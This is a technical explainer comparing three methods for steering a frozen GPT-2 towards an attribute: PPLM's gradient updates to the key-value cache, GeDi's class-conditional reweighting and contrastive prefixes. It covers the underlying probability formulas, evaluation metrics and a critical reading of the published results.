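# Steering a frozen language model towards an attribute: PPLM, GeDi and contrastive prefixes compared

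## The problem: changing what a model writes without retraining it

Controlled text generation aims to make a language model write text with a chosen property, called an *attribute*, such as positive sentiment, a sports topic or the absence of toxic language. A pretrained language model has no built-in setting for choosing an attribute. It has learned from its training text which words tend to follow which, and its output reflects the mix of tones and subjects in that text.

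Between 2019 and 2022, three groups proposed ways to add such a switch without retraining the model. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used gradients from a small classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it wrote. In *GeDi*, short for "generative discriminator", Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) left the activations alone and reweighted the choice of each next word, using a second language model as a classifier. In *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022) placed short blocks of learned vectors, called contrastive prefixes, in front of the text.

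In each of the original experiments, the *base model* (the pretrained model that does the writing) was a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with between 345 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and nobody had trained them to follow instructions. Li and Liang (2021) report in *Prefix-Tuning* that, in preliminary trials, GPT-2 failed at tasks such as summarising a table when asked in a plain English sentence, and only the much larger GPT-3 succeeded. Asking for a cheerful paragraph was therefore not the obvious solution it is now.

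### Predicting, choosing and storing tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For a text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The model therefore has to supply only one kind of quantity, a probability for every possible next token. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The opening words that the user supplies are the *prompt*.

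Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Australia. A good model puts most of the probability on Canberra but leaves some on Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding gets this question right but tends to repeat phrases. A common compromise is to sample from only the *k* most likely tokens (top-k sampling); another is to decode greedily with a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. Dathathri and colleagues sampled from the ten most likely tokens, while Krause and colleagues decoded greedily with a repetition penalty, so their published results differ in decoding as well as steering.

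GPT-2 is a transformer, a network in which each new token draws on the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. At every layer the network computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. Attention uses the keys to decide how much weight each earlier token gets, and then mixes the values in those proportions. Recomputing all these pairs at every step would be wasteful, so programs store them. The store is the *key-value cache*. Dathathri and colleagues write it as $H_t$ and summarise one step of the model as

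$$o_{t+1}, H_{t+1} = \mathrm{LM}(x_t, H_t)$$

At each step, the model takes the newest token and the cache $H_t$, and returns an extended cache and the output $o_{t+1}$, from which the program computes the next-token probabilities. The earlier text can affect the next prediction only through $H_t$. Changing the numbers in the cache, or adding entries to it, changes what the model writes from then on, even though the prompt stays the same.

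Freezing a model means keeping its weights fixed. The weights are the numbers set during training, 345 million of them in the medium-sized GPT-2. The network computes its activations, including the keys and values, afresh for each text, so a steering method can still change them. Such a method can also train something separate, such as a classifier or a set of extra vectors.

### The alternatives in 2019

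The standard method was full fine-tuning, which continues training every weight on text that has the attribute. Each attribute then needs its own stored copy of the model, as Li and Liang point out, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Yang and Klein (2021) add in *FUDGE* that it is hard to separate the attribute from everything else that distinguishes the new data from the old. A model tuned on favourable film reviews may well become more positive, but it may also start writing about films. Reinforcement learning replaces the example texts with a reward. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to tune GPT-2 towards text that people judged positive, but this also produced a separate model with a single purpose.

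The most thorough approach was CTRL, a transformer of 1.63 billion parameters that Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text. They marked each stretch of text with a *control code*, a label for its source or kind. The codes, about 50 in all, included Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and individual Reddit forums. Given the opening "A knife", CTRL writes about a scream and a spider when the code is for horror, and writes that the knife does its job well, with a star rating, when the code is for reviews. The control is good because the model learned $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of text given a code, directly from examples. But training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips, and the list of codes was fixed once it ended. Krause and colleagues add that a code naming a data source is of little help in specifying what the model should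 *not* write, such as toxic text.

### The formula behind the steering methods

The hope behind PPLM was to get a conditional model like CTRL out of two cheaper parts. Write $a$ for the attribute. Bayes' rule says that $p(x \mid a) = p(x)\,p(a \mid x)/p(a)$, and since $p(a)$ is the same for every text,

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The base model supplies $p(x)$. An *attribute classifier* (or discriminator) can estimate the other factor, the probability that a given text has the attribute. The two models don't need to be trained together. Dathathri and colleagues took the idea from work on images, where researchers had combined a general image generator with separate classifiers.

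One way to use the formula is to generate many complete texts and keep those that pass the classifier. Rejection sampling, as this is called, is correct in principle, but Yang and Klein note how inefficient it can be. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, a single success costs a thousand attempts on average. It would be better to steer while the text is still growing, which requires the same rule at the level of a single token. Holding the earlier tokens fixed, Bayes' rule gives

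$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{p(a \mid x_{\le t})}{p(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) sets the rule out in this form, with the denominator in place. The fraction compares the chance of ending up with the attribute after adding token $x_t$ with the chance before adding it. A token that improves the prospects gains probability and one that harms them loses it. The denominator does not depend on which token comes next, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

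$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,p(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

This is exact, and the trouble sits in its last factor. The attribute belongs to the finished text, but at step $t$ the text is unfinished. To get $p(a \mid x_{\le t})$ one has to average the classifier's verdict over every way in which the base model might go on:

$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(a \mid x_{\le t}, x_{>t})\;p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})$$

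*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls this sum the expected attribute probability. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, it has about $10^{86}$ terms. There is no known shortcut when the classifier is a neural network. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a classifier's score for a whole text cannot be computed by adding up separate contributions from each token.

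An ordinary sentiment classifier run on the unfinished text estimates how positive the fragment is as it stands, which is different from the last factor. For example, suppose the prompt is "The film was" and, with invented figures, the base model gives two next words equal probability, and each word can be followed by two possible endings.

| Next word | How the base model would finish | Chance of a positive sentence | Classifier's score for the fragment |
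|---|---|---|---|
| never | "never dull" (90%) or "never funny" (10%) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| fun | "fun throughout" (30%) or "fun for ten minutes, then tedious" (70%) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Without steering, 60% of the finished sentences are positive. The exact rule multiplies each word's probability by its value in the third column, which raises the probability of "never" to 75%. If the base model then completes the sentence without further steering, 75% of the results are positive. Multiplying by the last column instead raises the probability of "fun" to 82%, but only 41% of the finished sentences are positive, fewer than without steering.

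Real classifiers will rarely mislead this badly, and fragments often resemble the finished texts. But the difference between the two matters in practice, and *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) gives it as the reason off-the-shelf classifiers don't work for this kind of steering. Yang and Klein trained a predictor of the eventual outcome, and one of their examples shows what looking ahead can achieve. Their system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

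### Where each method acts

None of the three methods computes the sum. PPLM changes *activations*. At each step it alters the key-value cache along the gradient of a classifier applied only one token ahead. GeDi changes *output probabilities*, multiplying them by a score for the text up to and including each candidate word. This is the clearest example of *guided decoding*, in which a signal from another model changes the next-token probabilities during generation. Contrastive prefixes use *learned inputs*. A *prefix* here is a short block of key and value vectors that sits before the prompt's own activations and corresponds to no words. Qian and colleagues adopted this technique from Li and Liang. Training adjusts the prefix so that the frozen model directly approximates the left-hand side of the formula, $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a)$, without running a classifier during generation.

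Surveys group these methods in other ways. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, sort methods by the stage at which they intervene, with PPLM and GeDi under decoding-time intervention and prefix-tuning under prompt engineering. Lorandi and Belz (2023), in *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation*, classify PPLM under changes to the token distribution, GeDi under hybrids and contrastive prefixes under model fine-tuning, though they note that contrastive prefixes leave GPT-2's weights frozen. Grouping by where each method acts is more useful for comparing these three, because that determines what the method has to compute for every token and how much access to the base model it needs.

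Both PPLM and GeDi also have a setting for *control strength*, which determines how strongly they steer towards the attribute. In PPLM, a strength of zero gives back the base model. Bayes' rule has no such setting because it fixes the classifier's weight at one. Yang and Klein observe that a multiplier on the classifier's output would be trivial to add, but leave it out because it departs from the formula. Krause and colleagues do add a weight, and set it above one for stronger control. A method with a strength setting has a range of trade-offs between control and fluency rather than a single score, and published comparisons usually report only one point in that range.

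### How the papers measure success

*Attribute relevance* is the share of outputs that a judge finds to have the attribute. Krause and colleagues call it label fidelity, and a more recent term is control effectiveness. The judge is usually a classifier other than the one used for steering, and such classifiers make mistakes. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested three sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews and found accuracies of 95.2%, 90.5% and 85.7%. The least accurate was the one trained on Yelp reviews. They average the results from all three because the choice of classifier can change both the scores and the ranking of systems.

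People and classifiers can also disagree widely. Dathathri and colleagues report that 52.2% of texts from unsteered GPT-2 matched the target sentiment according to a classifier, but 19.3% did according to human annotators. Much of the gap probably comes from neutral text. The annotators could answer "neither", but a two-way classifier has to label neutral text positive or negative, and the label will match the target about half the time by chance.

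*Perplexity* stands in for fluency. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{1/n}$$

where the probabilities come from a language model that acts as judge. A perplexity of 40 means that the judge was on average as uncertain as if it had 40 equally likely tokens to choose from. Lower is better, with two reservations. The figure depends on the judge: Dathathri and colleagues used the original GPT and Qian and colleagues a larger GPT-2, so their numbers do not belong on one scale. And predictable text is not the same thing as good text. When Yang and Klein scored closing lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, the perplexity was 334, against 44 for GPT-2's attempts at the same lines. The 2026 study by Lorandi and Belz uses a different score, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which corrects for how rare the individual words are and for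 the length of the text.

A model that repeats itself can score well on perplexity, so most papers also report *distinct n-grams*, which is the number of different sequences of $n$ words divided by the total number of sequences of that length. "The cat saw the cat" has five words, three of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.6. Three of its four word pairs are different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.75. The ratio falls as the amount of text grows because common words recur. Dathathri and colleagues warn that CTRL's diversity scores in their comparison are higher partly because they drew fewer samples from it.

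The human ratings are either scores or comparisons. For fluency, Dathathri and colleagues had three annotators score each text from 1 ("not fluent at all") to 5 ("very fluent") and averaged the scores. For relevance, they showed pairs of texts and took a majority vote. Qian and colleagues showed crowd workers completions from several systems and asked them to pick the one with the best language and, separately, the one that best fitted the attribute. Comparisons rank the systems shown but don't measure the quality of each on an absolute scale, and the preferences can change when another system is added.

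## PPLM: pushing the model's activations with classifier gradients

PPLM adapts an image-generation technique from *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016). A classifier directed the generator towards a chosen class, such as pianos, and users could swap in another classifier without retraining the generator. Jason Yosinski co-wrote that paper and was later a senior author of the PPLM paper.

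Their procedure starts from some image $x$ and changes it step by step:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(a \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the image raises that quantity fastest. Following the first gradient therefore makes the image look more realistic, and following the second raises the probability that the classifier gives to class $a$. The multipliers $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how far each gradient moves the image, and the noise adds variety. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the realism term is necessary, because methods that followed the classifier alone produced "fooling" examples, which the classifier gave a high probability but people could not recognise.

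Text cannot be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can, because no word lies one hundredth of the way from "good" to "superb". Dathathri and colleagues therefore adjust the key-value cache, whose entries are numbers that can be changed slightly.

### One generation step

Suppose the prompt is "The potato" and the attribute is science. PPLM produces the next token as follows.

1. The base model computes next-token probabilities from the newest token and the cache $H_t$ (a forward pass).
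2. The attribute model turns the output into a score, $\log p(a \mid x)$.
3. A backward pass computes how the score would respond to a small change in each number in the cache. Training uses the same computation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.
4. PPLM changes the cache slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 with the altered cache, for 3 to 10 updates in all.
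6. A final forward pass with the altered cache gives new next-token probabilities. PPLM mixes them with the original ones and samples a token.

The update in step 4 is

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $\Delta H_t$ is the total change to the cache, which starts at zero for each new token. The numerator $g$ is the gradient from step 3, which shows how the score $\log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$ responds to each entry of $\Delta H_t$. The denominator is the length of that gradient, computed separately for each layer of the network and raised to the power $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the value in the sentiment experiments, every update moves each layer's part of the cache by a distance of exactly $\alpha$, however steep the gradient. The step size $\alpha$ thus acts as the control strength.

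The altered cache also feeds into the cache for the next token, so the changes build up as the text grows. Dathathri and colleagues describe them as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

Plug and Play Language Models modified the procedure in two ways for topics. It changed only the cache entries of the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent passages. It also divided by the largest gradient so far in the passage instead of the current one. The gradient tends to be small where a topical word would be out of place, so this change keeps the update small there too. The aim was for a topical word to appear somewhere in the passage, not at every position.

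### Keeping the text fluent

If PPLM only followed the classifier's gradient, it would soon produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly. Two safeguards keep it close to the base model, and they act as a substitute for the factor $p(x)$ in Bayes' rule.

One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Writing $p$ for the base model's next-token distribution and $\tilde p$ for the steered one,

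$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, p) = \sum_{w} \tilde p(w) \log \frac{\tilde p(w)}{p(w)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows when steering gives substantial probability to words that are unlikely under the base model. PPLM multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and subtracts it from the attribute score before taking the gradient, so each update balances a higher attribute score against a smaller divergence.

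The other safeguard works on the final probabilities. PPLM samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions,

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\; \tilde p^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\; p^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

where $\beta$ rescales the result so that it sums to one. At $\gamma_{gm} = 1$ only the steered distribution counts, and at 0 only the original. Values between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Suppose steering has raised a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1. With $\gamma_{gm} = 0.9$ the word gets $0.1^{0.9} \times 0.0001^{0.1} \approx 0.05$ before rescaling, about half of what steering gave it. A word that steering left alone keeps its value.

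The balance between the attribute and fluency depends on several settings chosen by hand, so PPLM does not sample from the exact distribution $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. Dathathri and colleagues show the effect of one setting, the step size, with "The potato" as the prompt and science as the topic. A step size of 0.001 gives something like an encyclopedia entry. At 0.01, their usual value for topics, the text cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University. A step size of 0.05 is too high, and the text starts repeating the word "experiment" after one sentence. One remedy was to stop the updates after the first 20 tokens and let the base model continue.

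### A word list or a small classifier

The simplest attribute model needs no training at all. For a topic, Dathathri and colleagues took a list of words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ (a "bag of words") from an educational website and defined

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \left( \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{t+1}[w_i] \right)$$

where $p_{t+1}[w_i]$ is the probability that the next token is $w_i$. Strictly, the sum is the chance that the next word comes from the list, which is not the same as the chance that the passage is about science. It still works as a signal, partly because words outside the list become more likely too. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". Changing the cache changes the context from which the model predicts every word, so a change that favours "laws" can also favour words that tend to occur near it.

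Sentiment is harder to capture in a word list, so PPLM uses a trained classifier instead. The classifier averages the vectors that the base model outputs at each position in the text, then applies a single layer to the average. This layer has about a thousand parameters per attribute, while the base model has 345 million. The classifier was trained on film reviews with sentiment labels (the SST-5 dataset), but its gradients were also useful for prompts unrelated to film, such as "The potato" and "The country".

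The classifier introduces a difficulty that the word list avoids. A word list can be scored directly on the next-token probabilities, but the classifier needs to read the next token. PPLM looks one token ahead:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log f(o_{:t+1},\, o_{t+2})$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $o_{:t+1}$ are the output vectors so far, and $o_{t+2}$ is the vector the base model would output after reading the next token. That token is sampled at random, and a gradient cannot pass through the sampling step because a tiny change to the cache either leaves the sampled token unchanged or replaces it with another.

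Dathathri and colleagues considered two standard ways around this problem, REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax trick, but expected both to slow the optimisation. PPLM instead averages the embeddings of all tokens (the vectors that represent them at the network's input), weighted by their steered probabilities, and passes this "soft" token to the base model as if it were a word. The average changes smoothly with the cache, so a gradient exists.

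The estimate is biased because the procedure scores the average embedding of the possible next words instead of averaging their scores. Suppose an embedding is a single number, −1 for "awful" and +1 for "superb", and a classifier measures strength of feeling by squaring it. If the two words are equally likely, their average score is 1, but their average embedding is 0, which scores 0. A transformer is far more complicated than a squaring function, but it is also nonlinear, and a blend of thousands of embeddings is unlike any input in its training data. The classifier also still scores an unfinished fragment, because the procedure does not extend the text beyond the next token.

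### How much of the effect comes from the gradients

PPLM also uses the attribute model to pick the best of several generated passages. Dathathri and colleagues generated ten passages at a time, discarded repetitive ones and ranked the rest by attribute score. They kept the best three for topics and only the best one for sentiment.

Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions of the system to separate the effects of gradient steering and ranking: plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with ranking, steering without ranking, and steering with ranking. The topic test used seven topics and 20 prompts, with three passages for each combination, giving 420 passages per version. The sentiment test used two target sentiments and 15 prompts, also with three passages per combination, giving 90 per version. Nine annotators supplied 7,560 annotations for topics and 1,620 for sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues also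 scored the sentiment passages with an external classifier they had trained on a different set of film reviews.

| Version | On topic (human) | Right sentiment (human) | Right sentiment (classifier) | Fluency, topic | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 39.6% | 64.4% | 3.39 | 2.79 |
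| Gradients and ranking | 51.7% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.52 | 3.29 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the first two topic figures. The breakdown by topic agrees with the order given here.)

For topics, nearly all the improvement comes from the gradients. They raise plain GPT-2's score by 36 percentage points, while ranking adds about five with or without them. For sentiment, ranking alone does as well as the gradients alone, since a gap of two points means little with 90 passages. PPLM reaches its published sentiment result of 73.7% only when it uses both.

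Gradients alone raised the share of passages with positive sentiment from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share with negative sentiment only from 34.8% to 37.8%. Both shares exceeded 70% only after ranking was added. In a smaller test on clickbait, relevance was 36.3% for plain GPT-2, 33.3% with gradients alone and 60.7% with the full system.

Dathathri and colleagues say ranking helps more with sentiment because GPT-2 already writes, for example, negative text fairly often, which leaves something to select. This can't fully explain the difference, because positive passages were rarer in GPT-2's output than on-topic ones, yet ranking raised their share from 3.7% to 28.1%. Selection was also stricter for sentiment, keeping one passage in ten rather than one in three, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The classifier may also rank passages more accurately than a word list does.

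Ranking also hides part of the fluency loss caused by steering. Steering towards a sentiment without ranking lowered the human fluency score from 3.54 to 2.79 on the five-point scale, and ranking recovered about two thirds of the drop. Perplexity did not reflect the drop, since it was 42.1 for plain GPT-2 and 41.8 for the steered text.

Later papers often use PPLM as a baseline, so it matters whether they include the ranking step. An experiment that applies the gradient updates and keeps the first passage is testing the version that scored 39.6% with human judges, compared with 73.7% for the version with ranking. A rival method that produces one passage per prompt is at a disadvantage against a PPLM that ranks ten. Classifier scores should also be compared with other classifier scores, not with human ratings. Lorandi and Belz re-ran PPLM and found 73.8% for sentiment and 72.1% for topic.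 Their sentiment score falls between the original study's external classifier scores of 64.4% without ranking and 78.8% with it.

### Differences between topics

The average across topics combines widely varying results. For each topic, the table shows the share of passages that human judges rated on-topic for PPLM and two competing systems: CTRL, the large model with built-in control codes, and weighted decoding, which adjusts the next-token probabilities directly.

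| Topic | Plain GPT-2 | Gradients only | Gradients and ranking | CTRL | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 20.0% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 50% | 35.0% |
| Computers | 8.3% | 5.8% | 64.4% | 35% | 40.0% |
| Science | 24.4% | 49.4% | 61.7% | 40% | 40.0% |
| Religion | 5.2% | 56.9% | 54.2% | 100% | 28.3% |
| Space | 7.2% | 4.7% | 45.0% | no code | 10.0% |
| Legal | 6.7% | 28.9% | 40.6% | 25% | 63.3% |
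| Military | 4.4% | 18.9% | 27.2% | no code | 33.3% |

Dathathri and colleagues conclude that religion, science and politics are easier to control than computers and space, but this is doubtful because the gradients-only figures for computers and space may be misprinted. Both are outliers, and with them the column averages 34%, not the 46.9% that the paper reports. If the decimal points are misplaced and the true values are 58% and 47%, the average is about 47%. With ranking, computers is also the second-easiest topic of the seven.

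Military text was the hardest to obtain from the full system, even though its word list is one of the longest, with more than 100 entries. The length may be part of the problem, because the list includes words like "company", "general", "leave" and "major", which PPLM can use to raise the score without making the passage military. The list for space has only 18 words, nearly all of them clearly about space.

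Dathathri and colleagues also paired prompts with topics that don't fit them, which required two or three times the usual step size. "The chicken" with a military topic produced a story about a chicken-shaped "killer drone", and "The pizza" with space produced a passage about a restaurant with "space for an outdoor space space". They also combined several attribute models, such as politics with positive sentiment, but give only sample passages for these mixtures, not scores.

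### Comparisons with other systems

In the comparisons with other systems, annotators saw a passage from the full version of PPLM next to one from a competitor, so PPLM's score differs between comparisons.

| Competitor | Attribute | Passages per system | Competitor's relevance | PPLM's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | topic | 100 | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| CTRL | sentiment | 30 | 76.7% | 70.0% |
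| Weighted decoding | topic | 420 | 35.7% | 47.8% |
| Weighted decoding | sentiment | 90 | 18.9% | 61.1% |
| RL-tuned GPT-2 | positive sentiment | 45 | 13.3% | 84.4% |

CTRL and PPLM perform about equally well. They differ by two passages out of 30 on sentiment and by six points on 100 topic passages, both within the range of chance. (The paper's running text gives sentiment scores of 73.7% for PPLM and 80.0% for CTRL, but the first comes from the ablation and the second is CTRL's score on positive text alone.) This is a good result for a 345-million-parameter model with a tiny classifier against one of 1.6 billion parameters, but the conditions were unequal. PPLM's passages were selected from batches of ten, while CTRL supplied one passage per prompt. CTRL also had no codes for military or space, so the comparison left out those topics. On topics, CTRL's text had much lower perplexity, 24.5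 against 44.0, though human fluency scores were nearly identical at 3.63 and 3.61.

Weighted decoding is the most informative comparison because it uses the same attribute models without changing the cache. For topics, it multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11. For sentiment, it multiplied each candidate's probability by the classifier's score for the text including that candidate, which is the simplest form of guided decoding. This had no visible effect on sentiment, as its result of 18.9% was practically the same as plain GPT-2's. One likely reason is that the classifier works on an average over the whole text, so one more word barely changes the score and nearly all candidates get the same multiplier.

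From this, Dathathri and colleagues infer that shifting activations is more effective than reweighting the output. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they themselves call weighted decoding a weak baseline, did not rank its passages, and did not try a classifier designed to distinguish between candidate words. Still, PPLM's gradients alone scored higher in the ablation (46.9% on topic, 39.6% on sentiment), which suggests that ranking does not explain the whole gap. On legal and military text, weighted decoding scored higher than the full system.

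The result for the GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had tuned with reinforcement learning is hard to interpret. Annotators found the right sentiment in 13.3% of its passages in the main table and 26.7% in the appendix, but the figure from the external classifier was 77.8%, close to PPLM's 78.8%. PPLM's lead therefore comes entirely from the human judgments. The tuned model's passages were unusual, with a perplexity of 217, though annotators still gave them 3.31 for fluency.

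PPLM can also steer away from an attribute by reversing the gradient. With a toxicity classifier, this reduced the share of toxic continuations of adversarial prompts from 63.6% to 4.6%.

### Later work on activations

PPLM is slow because every token requires several backward passes as well as forward ones. Some later methods also alter a frozen model's activations but need less computation during generation. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky et al., 2025), like PPLM, changes the key-value cache, but only once per text. It builds the change from written examples of step-by-step reasoning, and small models steered this way reason more explicitly and score better on reasoning tests.

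Gradients are still useful for finding which direction to push the activations. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use them in *GrAInS* to identify the input tokens that most favour a preferred answer over a worse one, then turn these into steering vectors for each layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model more than 20 times the size of PPLM's GPT-2, they report a 13.22% improvement in accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

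## GeDi: classifying every candidate word with a second language model

GeDi multiplies each candidate word's probability by a classifier's score. The same method had no visible effect on sentiment in the PPLM experiments, but GeDi's classifier is a language model and separates the candidates much more sharply. Krause and colleagues developed GeDi at Salesforce Research, and three members of the team had earlier worked on CTRL.

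### Two passes instead of 50,000

An ordinary classifier gives each text one score. To learn how each possible next word would affect the sentiment, a program has to append each word to the text in turn and run the classifier again. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so generating a single token this way would take about 50,000 forward passes.

A language model returns a probability for every word in the vocabulary in one pass, and GeDi derives its class scores from those probabilities. The classifier is a small language model similar to CTRL. For sentiment, Krause and colleagues fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews, each preceded by a control code for "positive" or "negative". The resulting class-conditional model predicts the next word of a positive or negative review, depending on the code.

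Bayes' rule turns these predictions into a classification. Write $c$ for the desired code, $\bar c$ for the opposite one and $p_\theta$ for the class-conditional model. If the training data hold equally many texts of each class,

$$p_\theta(c \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{\le t} \mid c)}{p_\theta(x_{\le t} \mid c) + p_\theta(x_{\le t} \mid \bar c)}$$

The text belongs to whichever class makes it easier to predict. In a blog post about the method, Krause and colleagues give the example "It was amazing, I loved it!" The model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over the tokens) is 2.4 under the positive code and 2.9 under the negative one, so the sentence is classified as positive. A language model used this way is called a *generative discriminator*.

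During generation, the class-conditional model processes the text so far twice in parallel, once under each code. Each pass gives a probability for every candidate next word. The program already has the probabilities of the earlier words from previous steps, so it can get each candidate's class probability with simple arithmetic. An ordinary classifier built on a network of the same size would need 50,000 passes, one per candidate, or about 25,000 times as many. The guiding model and the base model must share a vocabulary because GeDi combines their probabilities token by token.

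The class probability also takes into account how the text might continue. $p_\theta(x_{\le t} \mid c)$ is the probability that a text of class $c$ *begins* this way, however it goes on. Bayes' rule therefore estimates what share of the reviews with this opening are positive as a whole, which is close to the expected attribute probability in the exact rule. "The film was never" can score well if favourable reviews often start like that. But the estimate assumes that the text will continue as a film review, while the base model may continue it as something else, such as a chapter of a novel.

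### Why the film vocabulary cancels out

The published paper illustrates the calculation with the opening "The party was" and four possible next words.

| Next word | Probability under "positive" | Probability under "negative" | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

"Cinematic" is an odd word for a party, but it has the highest probability under both codes because the second model was fine-tuned only on film reviews. If this model generated the text, the topic would soon shift from the party to a film. The class probability in the last column avoids this problem. "Cinematic" is equally likely in good and bad reviews, so its class probability is 0.5, the same as that of "okay", and the base model's probabilities determine the choice between the two.

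The cancellation works only for words that are equally common in both classes. A film term that appears mostly in favourable reviews would still get a boost, and "Oscar" may well be one.

### The exponent

GeDi combines the class probability with the base model's own prediction:

$$p_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto p_{\mathrm{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p_\theta(c \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $\omega = 1$, which raises the probability of "amazing" relative to "okay" by a factor of only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Krause and colleagues used far larger values of $\omega$. At $\omega = 20$, the factor is $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000. If the base model gave "okay" a probability of 10% and "amazing" 0.01%, "amazing" would still end up about 127 times as likely.

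A factor of this size can override grammar. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, give an example with the prompt "The painting". The word "good" has a probability of 0.1 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, while "of" has 0.03 and 0.05. The positive class probability is therefore 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of". "Of" is a natural next word and "good" is not, but at $\omega = 20$ the weighting favours "good" over "of" by a factor of about 49 million. Zhong and colleagues use the term *attribute collapse* for the rapid fall in fluency once the control strength passes a critical value, which happens because words typical of the attribute replace the ordinary words a sentence needs.

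### Dividing the evidence by the length

The figures so far leave out a correction that changes them a great deal. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from all the tokens, so in a long text the class probability gets very close to 0 or 1 and stays there. The sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" has about eight tokens, and a difference in loss of 0.5 per token makes it 98% likely to be positive. After 40 tokens with the same difference, the odds are 485 million to one. A next word nine times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones would cut the odds to 54 million to one, so the text would still be almost certain to be classed as positive. Every candidate then gets almost the same multiplier, which leaves the steering with almost no effect.

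Krause and colleagues therefore take the $t$-th root of each probability, where $t$ is the current length:

$$p_\theta(c \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{\le t} \mid c)^{1/t}}{p_\theta(x_{\le t} \mid c)^{1/t} + p_\theta(x_{\le t} \mid \bar c)^{1/t}}$$

This uses the average evidence per token instead of the total. The example sentence now has a class probability of 62%, and a longer text with the same average would too. But the root also shrinks the influence of each new word. The table below shows this for a word that, like "amazing", is nine times as likely under the desired code, when all the earlier tokens are neutral and $\omega = 20$. These figures follow from the two formulas, but Krause and colleagues do not give them.

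| Position of the word ($t$) | Class probability | Gain over a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 127,000-fold |
| 3 | 0.68 | 400-fold |
| 10 | 0.55 | 8-fold |
| 40 | 0.51 | 1.7-fold |

So the strength of control varies across a text even when $\omega$ is fixed. The effect on the same word is overwhelming near the start and slight 40 tokens later.

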